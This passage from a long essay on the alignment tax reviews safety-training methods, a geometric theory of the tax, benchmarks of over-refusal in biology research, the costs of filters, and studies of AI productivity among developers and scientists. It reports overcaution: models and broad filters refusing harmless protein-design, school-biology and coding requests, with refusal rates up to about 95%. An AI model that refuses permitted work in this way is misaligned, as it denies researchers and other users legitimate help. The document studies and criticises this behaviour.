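*SAVeR²* replaces most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scores each response to a harmful request on four points: whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two are consistent, and whether the refusal offers the user something useful. The training also includes mathematics and coding problems, and it alters a safety step only when it would conflict with reasoning.

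Sun, Liu and colleagues tried this on versions of DeepSeek-R1. The average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7-billion model and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14-billion one. The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU. Changes this small may be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 7-billion model had a larger loss on one of the five tests, dropping six points in coding.

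The claim in *SAVeR²* to have effectively eliminated the tax is therefore nearly right for these averages, but projection is only part of the reason. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on a mathematics test before any safety training, 93.1% after safety training with projection, and 90.6% after safety training without it. Much of the improvement over Huang and colleagues' results probably comes from using reinforcement learning instead of training on refusals.

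The training also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests, which mathematics tests don't measure. Sun, Liu and colleagues gave it harmless requests from three test sets designed to measure over-refusal. The original model refused 5% of them, and the version whose safety scores match those in the paper's main comparison refused 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%, and the model's average safety score fell from 99% to 96%.

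Developers could also begin alignment training earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. On questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The average score on seven tests of ability fell by at most four points. A full run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, but most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model might act differently as an agent with real tools.

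### A geometric account

These experiments measure the tax only after the fact. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a way to predict it. A language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in this space, as does each capability. Alignment training shifts the state by a limited distance because it penalizes drifting from the starting model.

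The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace, which is the set of all directions that can be made by combining the capability directions:

$$\tau = \lVert P_C v \rVert^2$$

Here *v* is the unit vector in the safety direction, and *P*<sub>C</sub>*v* is its projection onto the capability subspace. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, the rate is cos²α. This gives a rate of 0.25 at 60 degrees, about 0.03 at 80 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees.

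If a developer must leave the capability unchanged, the largest possible safety gain is √(1 − τ) times the gain from ignoring capability altogether. That is 87% at 60 degrees, where the rate τ is 0.25, and 98% at 80 degrees. A rate of 0.25 therefore does not mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability. Orthogonal gradient projection relies on similar geometry, but it works with directions in the model's parameters, whereas Young's theory works with directions in its internal state.

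Squaring also removes the sign. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, yet under Young's definitions a step straight towards safety raises the capability at 60 degrees and lowers it at 120. The rate is best read as a measure of how entangled safety and the capability are. A developer also needs to know which way the capability moves to tell whether the entanglement is harmful or beneficial.

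Young splits the rate into two parts. One shrinks as models grow, because larger models have more room to keep unrelated features apart. The other remains at any size because the tasks themselves overlap. Persuasive writing and manipulation, for example, both depend on modelling the reader's beliefs. Researchers could tell the two parts apart by measuring the rate for one task across models of different sizes. If the rate levels off instead of continuing to fall, the tax comes from the task itself and is not just an engineering problem.

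The theory assumes that models encode safety and capability as straight directions. There is evidence that they encode some simple concepts this way, including refusal, but if the encoding is curved, the angles won't capture the trade-off. The theory also covers only small changes to a model and only its average behaviour, so it can't predict how much capability a model would lose by being made to resist a determined attacker. The paper contains no experiments. Young points out that the theory fits Huang and colleagues' results, but acknowledges that many other theories would too.

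### Refusing legitimate research

A biologist is more likely to notice a refusal than a few lost points on a mathematics test. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refused research requests in protein design. The researchers, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote 47 sets of three prompts, keeping the task the same within each set while making the target more dangerous. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is first a human protein, then one from the tuberculosis bacterium, and then a bacterial toxin that the US government controls.

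Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest rate. The prompts are divided equally among three levels of danger, so even if Kimi refused every request in the two riskier groups, it must also have refused more than 80% of the harmless ones.

A low refusal rate does not prove good judgement, though. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse and put each to every model five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. The researchers scored how well models told the cases apart using Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate for the most dangerous targets minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

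xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79. It refused all 75 of the plainly harmful requests but ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Its result suggests that much of the over-refusal in other models is avoidable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions but was no better at detecting dangerous targets, which suggests that it refused more harmless work.

The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 6 to 78. Nearly all of those refusals cited safety policy in much the same form, so Weidener and colleagues suspect that a filter around the model caused them, more than the model's own reasoning. This matters to researchers who try to explain their requests. In a smaller test of five models, changing the standing instructions moved refusal rates by 27 to 87 percentage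 points for other companies' models, but by at most seven for Anthropic's.

A refusal does more damage when an agent runs the analysis, because it can stop the whole job. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a false refusal, a job with 20 steps has a 33% chance of stopping before the end.

Complaints grew in July 2026, when Anthropic restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected users' screenshots of the model blocking school biology and a question about open problems in cancer research. The screenshots are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often. According to the model's notice, its safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag routine work in coding, cybersecurity or biology. Security researchers have a similar problem to biologists,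 since someone repairing a weakness may ask the same first question as someone exploiting it. The notice included no error rate for either group.

Anthropic said it used the broad filters because they let it offer more advanced abilities sooner. In Leike's terms, the company shortened the time to deployment, but users had to deal with false alarms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards for Mythos 5. Giving both systems the same legitimate biology tasks would come close to measuring how much the safeguards hinder such work.

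Better filters would help, but some of the difficulty comes from biology itself, because the same request can serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic blocked several researchers in 2026, one of whom wanted help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company could not tell whether the researchers' intentions were benign, and acted partly because they had concealed their work. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Fable 5 now rejects such dual-use biology requests entirely.

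When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 comes from someone planning harm, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 legitimate ones. That may still be worthwhile if a single successful attack could start a pandemic. But the wrongly blocked requests come mostly from a few fields, so the average rate across all users will look small even if a virologist finds the system useless.

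### Paying for safeguards with every request

A developer pays for safety training once per model, but pays for a filter each time someone uses the system. Sun, Zhang and colleagues note that external safety checks also add delay and make the system more complicated. The extra computing depends mainly on the size of the checking model. A checking model with a twentieth as many parameters as the main model, processing the same text, adds very roughly 5% to the computing bill. That figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and it excludes the cost of staff who review flagged conversations and handle appeals.

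The delay depends on when the filter checks the answer. If it has to approve the complete answer, the user sees nothing until the whole answer has been written and checked. A filter that checks the text as it appears causes less delay but may cut an answer off halfway. Safety reasoning inside the model also takes time. The version of *SAVeR²* that reduces over-refusal trains the model to write an assessment of whether a request is dangerous before doing the task, so every user waits for the assessment, even when the request is harmless.

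How much a given alignment tax matters depends on what the system is used for. Leike argued that lower performance would matter less in a system that does alignment research for its own developer, because the system would not have to compete for customers. A long delay would still be serious, because the research has to keep pace with the abilities of new models.

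## What workplace experiments have measured

A few lost points on a benchmark matter to an employer only if they change how much work people get done. Workplace experiments try to measure that change directly. Many involve software developers, whose tools record their work in detail.

### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

The 19% slowdown among experienced programmers mentioned earlier comes from a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large public software projects they already knew well. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

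Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to either allow or prohibit generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Fixing the tasks before the coin toss makes the result easier to interpret. An assistant that writes longer code increases the number of lines produced, and a developer can split one change into three, but neither means that more work got done. Becker and colleagues measured how long each task took, including any corrections that a reviewer asked for:

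$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Over 246 tasks, developers took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own predictions of how long the tasks would take.

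Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have thought they finished in 1 hour 36 minutes when they had taken about 2 hours 23. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

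Screen recordings partly explain the result. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to add. The projects were large and complex, and depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

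That last figure allows a rough estimate of how much time reviewing added. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, reviewing takes 9% of the 119 minutes, or about 11 minutes. Without any reviewing, the task would still take 108 minutes, longer than by hand. A more reliable assistant might also have saved time on prompting and debugging.

The result applies to experts working on code they know, with tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues note that it does not rule out large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

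### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR (2026) began repeating the experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. The new trial included 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
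| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates moved towards a saving, but both new intervals include zero. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The bias began with recruitment. Participants had to agree to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers said they would not want to, even for $50 an hour on work they had chosen themselves. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to decline.

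The developers who joined chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. This left out tasks on which AI saves the most time. One developer, for example, avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving per task is 22%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, which is correct for those tasks but far too low for all the developer's work. Assigning the submitted tasks by coin toss can't fix this, because it only makes the ones done with AI comparable to the ones done without it.

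More data went missing after the coin toss, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand. One finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks, working by hand would look faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took, and the resulting error could go in either direction.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The researchers had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part regardless of what they thought of AI.

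The refusals don't necessarily show that AI makes developers faster. People who turn down paid work to avoid giving up a tool presumably gain something from it, but they may gain comfort more than speed. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers in the first trial also believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

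### Trials with other professionals

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Each did a task from their own profession, such as revising a financial report, with one of 13 language models or with none. Tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus a $15 bonus if expert graders gave the result at least 5 out of 7.

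Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Base pay per minute rose by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24, because people finished sooner. Including bonuses, earnings per minute rose by 146%, from $0.73 to $1.79. Chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large (*p* was 0.001 or lower for all three). The 146% depends on a bonus scheme that doubled the pay for a task when its grade rose from 4 to 5, and few employers would value that improvement so highly.

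Nearly all of the gain came from analysis and writing. AI added only $0.34 a minute, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. It added $1.58 a minute on the other tasks. Participants used a text chat with few tools, so an agent that could operate the software might have helped them more.

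The 13 models differed in release date and training compute. Tasks took 8% less time for each year later a model was released (*p* ≈ 0.04), and 6.3% less for each tenfold increase in training compute. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly improvement to compute and 44% to "algorithmic progress", which covers better architectures, data, training procedures and alignment. Together, these algorithmic factors account for about 3.5 percentage points a year, but the estimate does not separate alignment's contribution from the others.

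The yearly figure may also overstate progress between models. Merali placed the people without AI at November 2022 on the time scale, before any of the later models, so part of the trend could reflect the benefit of having a model at all.

Models trained with more compute produced better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work. Merali suggests that people stopped improving the result once it was good enough. If so, a better-aligned model might save them time without improving the finished work, and a study that measured only the quality of the work would miss that benefit.

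*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment on how AI affects teamwork at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The experiment examined performance, the sharing of expertise and the social side of collaboration. According to Imas's running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, 776 employees worked on tasks resembling product development. AI improved the solutions of both individuals and teams. It also narrowed the gap between technical and commercial specialists, whose ideas became more balanced.

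This is useful to a company, but it makes the system's reliability more important. A marketing specialist who proposes a technical solution with an AI system's help relies on it where they are least able to check its work.

Imas summarises an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. When tasks were within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted confident but wrong answers. A model that signalled its uncertainty might have prevented some of that loss, but the experiment didn't test one.

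Gains and losses can also cancel out in an average. Imas describes a five-month experiment in which 640 small-business owners in Kenya received either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but businesses that were already doing well improved by roughly 15%, while weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse. At a large software company, by contrast, an assistant helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced gained 30% to 35%. The results may differ because a support assistant can pass on answers that have worked before, whereas a business owner has to judge whether new advice is any good.

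Using AI can also reduce learning. In another trial in the same review, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but the difference was not significant.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 trial of Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into interactive designs. The researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty product designers and 50 product managers made three changes to a social-media app, half of each group with Figma Make and half by hand. The clock stopped only when a moderator confirmed that the design matched a reference image, so nobody could save time by handing in an incorrect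 design.

Among people who finished the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Product managers gained the most, while designers, when analyzed separately, had no significant overall saving. Counting only people who finished weakens the comparison, because the tool may have helped some slow workers finish who would otherwise have given up. The two groups of finishers would then not be comparable.

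### From more code to more software

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, although a typical study used only five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence supports no simple answer for every setting. The results are mixed partly because some measures are much closer than others to software that people use.

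*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it adds the change to the project. The developers had unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

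By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. Other things changed at the company in that time, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 divided by 1.2, or a factor of 1.25.

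The main estimate is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. The true size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Other methods, which estimate a single average increase, give results from about 14% to 42%, and the lowest estimates were not clearly distinguishable from zero. The gain was much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant), which fits METR's first result.

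The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each had about twice as much to review. The company coped mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

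Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sign that AI-written changes led to more bug fixes soon afterwards. But these measures would miss undiscovered faults and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company got some of its extra output by having people check less of it. Whether that was wise depends on how reliable the unchecked code is, which a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

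Spending on Claude Code also rose far faster than output, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

A pull request still needs more work before it becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at every stage up to release. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

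The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents the developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
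| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI appeared to increase output seventeenfold when measured by lines of code, but by only 30% when measured by releases. Users may have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

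Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort such as reviewing and coordinating. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A* and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

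Here θ measures how much the stage depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily more of that input can replace effort. Their data fit a σ of 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%. Even an unlimited supply would raise output by no more than 26%, because people would still have to review the code and decide what to release.

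### Comparing one assistant with another

Nearly all of these studies compare work done with AI to work done without it. METR's developers did some tasks without AI, and He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output. Their figures therefore can't be used to separate the effects of an AI's capability from those of its alignment.

The model that Demirer and colleagues use does suggest how alignment could matter. When an agent produces work that people must review, they write the useful output as

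$$\min(a,\ \varphi h)$$

where *a* is the amount the agent produces, *h* is the time people spend reviewing, and φ is the amount they can review in an hour. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, reviewers have ten hours and φ is 4. Only 40 changes become useful. A faster agent would add nothing, but raising φ to 8 would double the useful output to 80. A better-aligned agent would probably raise φ, because reviewers would have fewer unrequested changes to look for. A more capable agent that made fewer honest mistakes would raise it too, and the study does not separate the two.

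In June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the cutoff to compare 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also found that developers who upgraded to newer Claude models at other times in 2026 merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who did not switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

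Before Fable 5's release, its eventual users were already merging 93% of their pull requests within a week, so a better model had little room to improve the first measure. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who opened the request also merged it in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge is weak evidence of quality. The two models also have different safeguards. Fable 5 returned in July with broad filters that could flag routine coding, so the estimate may combine the benefit of greater ability with the drawbacks of those filters.

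A trial comparing two versions of one model that differ only in alignment training would also avoid much of the bias in METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI.

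## How scientists use AI assistants and what they gain

Scientific output is even harder to measure than software output. A company can count an app's users, but other scientists may need years to find out whether a paper is correct and important. Most studies of AI assistants in science therefore measure how much scientists use them and how much time they believe this saves.

Scientists have taken up AI quickly. In June 2024 two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, invited all their staff to answer a survey about AI. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) analysed 6,215 complete responses from researchers, which were broadly representative of both organisations. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), citing what appears to be the same survey, reports that 43.2% used AI to write code, one of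 the two most common uses. Aiken (2026) cites a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% felt adequately trained, and 22% of the American respondents expected the tools to improve the quality of their work.

Two studies from autumn 2026 go into more detail about what scientists do with assistants. Both come from companies that sell them.

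### Seven hours a week, by scientists' own estimate

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines three sources of data. Most of the team work at Google or Google DeepMind, and some work at MIT's FutureTech research group.

Their first source was a sample of about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models. To pick out the scientific work, they used a classifier to remove personal and educational conversations, kept only the occupations in which research is concentrated, and used a second classifier to remove non-scientists in those occupations. The second source was an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models for tasks such as predicting protein structures or forecasting the weather. The third was a survey of 637 scientists.

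Scientists used language models for coding, general analysis and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and simulations in their own field, with little overlap between the two. Those surveyed used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. This limits how much of AI's value to science we can credit to alignment. A protein model, for example, takes a sequence and returns a structure without having to interpret a request, so its value owes very little to the training that makes an assistant follow instructions.

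On average, the surveyed scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already allow for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it has a net saving of about five and a quarter hours.

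The hours come only from the survey, not from Gemini's logs. Hall points out that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users.

### What academics ask ChatGPT to do

In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to OpenAI's models. Shan and Chatterji hold positions at OpenAI, and Liao is a paid contractor there.

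The academics belonged to a programme that gives researchers free access to OpenAI's best models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* explains that applicants had to work at selected universities with a high level of research activity and describe how they intended to use the models. Those accepted could invite up to four collaborators. The sample therefore consists of people who wanted ChatGPT enough to apply for it and some of their collaborators.

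Reading and learning (28%) and writing and communication (27%) made up over half of the average scientist's messages, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

Many scientists also used ChatGPT when deciding what to study. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* summary page says that 68% used it to develop research ideas, which according to 智东西 means that they sent at least three such messages. The scientist usually provided the starting point. In about 35% of these messages scientists brought a specific problem, in about 36% they asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had, and in about 23% they asked it to propose a research question. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose ideas when exploring a direction, but typically supplied the idea themselves once they were working out a specific question. As Liao has pointed out, nobody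 knows yet how many of ChatGPT's ideas end up in published papers.

Scientists followed up on about a third of requests, on average, to ask for clarification, checking or changes. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request called for more expertise.

A scientist might follow up because the model misunderstood the request, made a mistake, or gave a good answer that prompted a further thought, so the one-third is not an error rate. Someone who doesn't follow up may have checked the answer elsewhere or not at all. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites interviews with 14 scientists who programmed with AI and mostly checked the code informally, by running it and looking at the output, reading it line by line, or asking the tool to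 explain it. Running the code reveals a crash but often not a plausible wrong number, and the model's explanation may repeat its mistake.

Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the academics. According to 智东西, the respondents estimated that work of the same quality would take about 1.9 times as long without AI. Their estimates ranged by type of work, from 1.35 times as long for research administration to 2.83 times for research software. The most common difficulty, reported by 45.4%, was the time it took to check and correct the output.

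The two companies' figures are compatible. At a ratio of 1.9, each hour of work with AI saves 0.9 hours, so a scientist who saves seven hours a week would be working with AI for nearly eight. But both figures are willing users' estimates of their own productivity, and METR's programmers misjudged their own. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, relays similar doubts that *Nature* reported about the OpenAI study. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville said that people are poor judges of their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts especially so. The study has also not been peer reviewed, and OpenAI sorted the messages with automatic tools to protect the scientists' privacy, so nobody could check the sorting by hand.

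### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists who put the time they save back into research might publish more. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 41 million natural science papers (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, 2026). Tech Times reports that the study found scientists who used AI published about 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received about 4.84 times as many citations (*AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds*, 2026). These figures imply about 1.6 times as many citations per paper.

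It is very unlikely that AI tripled anyone's output. Early adopters may already have had more money, more students and better computers. If a group that already published six papers a year adopts AI and a group that published two does not, the first will publish three times as much as the second even if AI does nothing for it. Citation comparisons have a similar problem, because papers in fashionable fields attract more citations and AI spread early in some of those fields. Tech Times also cautions that the researchers had to make judgement calls about what counts as using AI.

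The study provides even less evidence about assistants. Its papers go back to 1980, but models that follow written instructions only became widely available in 2022. For most of that period, "AI" meant methods such as a neural network trained to classify images. Hao and colleagues also identified AI use from papers' titles and abstracts, so a chemist who used ChatGPT only to edit a paper's prose would count as a non-user.

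A study of more than two million preprints, published in *Science* in December 2025, is more relevant to assistants. Scientists who used language models posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts, according to Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*. This is also only an association, but the increase is much more believable than a tripling. The researchers also found that papers with more complex writing used to be more likely to be published, but that among papers written with AI help, more complex writing made publication less likely. Editors who once used the writing as a rough guide to quality now have to read more closely, and they have more manuscripts to read.

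Some reviewers use AI to handle the extra reading. According to 许, more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used it to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this. The reviewer saves time and the assistant does what the reviewer asked, but a careless review harms the editor and the author.

Hao and colleagues also found that science as a whole narrowed. According to Persuasion's summary, AI use was associated with a nearly 5% smaller range of topics and a 22% drop in how much researchers engaged with one another's work. Tech Times suggests this happens because AI is most useful where data is already plentiful and methods are established, so scientists who want to publish more move towards those areas, and the citations they earn there attract others.

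AI can increase the number of papers scientists publish while narrowing the range of topics they study. Suppose ten scientists each work on a different topic and publish one paper a year. Two of the topics have large datasets, and AI lets anyone working on them publish three papers a year. Three of the other scientists switch to those two topics, which is a sensible choice for their own careers. The ten now publish 20 papers a year instead of ten, but on only seven topics.

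Like the rise in output, the narrowing of topics may not have been caused by AI. Fields with good data might have attracted scientists anyway, and AI may have followed them. A narrower range is also not always worse, since scientists sometimes benefit from concentrating on an area that a new method has opened up. The loss is serious if the abandoned topics included the ones that would have led to a surprising discovery, but we can't tell whether they did by counting papers.

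AI assistants could broaden or narrow the range of questions scientists study. The scientists in Google's survey reported more insights from other fields, which makes sense if an assistant can explain an unfamiliar literature in an afternoon. They also reported a shift towards safer questions. According to 许, the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik worries that scientists who ask AI for ideas will converge on the same popular subjects. Persuasion cites some evidence of this from outside science. In a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays, each additional human-written essay added more new ideas than each additional AI-written one, and the gap grew with the number of essays.

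If this happens in science, individual users will find it hard to notice. A scientist who asks for a promising research question may get a good one, and the assistant has done what its user intended. The harm comes from thousands of others getting much the same answer. This is an externality, so training a model on individual users' approval would not correct it. Physics World quotes one proposed remedy, which is to build AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data instead of only analysing what they already have.

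### Why faster analysis may not bring faster discovery

A biologist reads the literature, settles on a hypothesis, runs an experiment, analyses the data and writes the paper, and most of these steps can't start until the one before is finished. The table shows a hypothetical project in which AI doubles the speed of everything except the experiment, which is close to what OpenAI's respondents estimated for their work with AI.

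| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and planning | 20 | 10 |
| Laboratory experiment | 50 | 50 |
| Analysis | 15 | 7.5 |
| Writing | 15 | 7.5 |
| Whole project | 100 | 75 |

In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 2, so the project goes 1.33 times as fast. Even if the reading, analysis and writing took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. The same arithmetic applies to whole economies.

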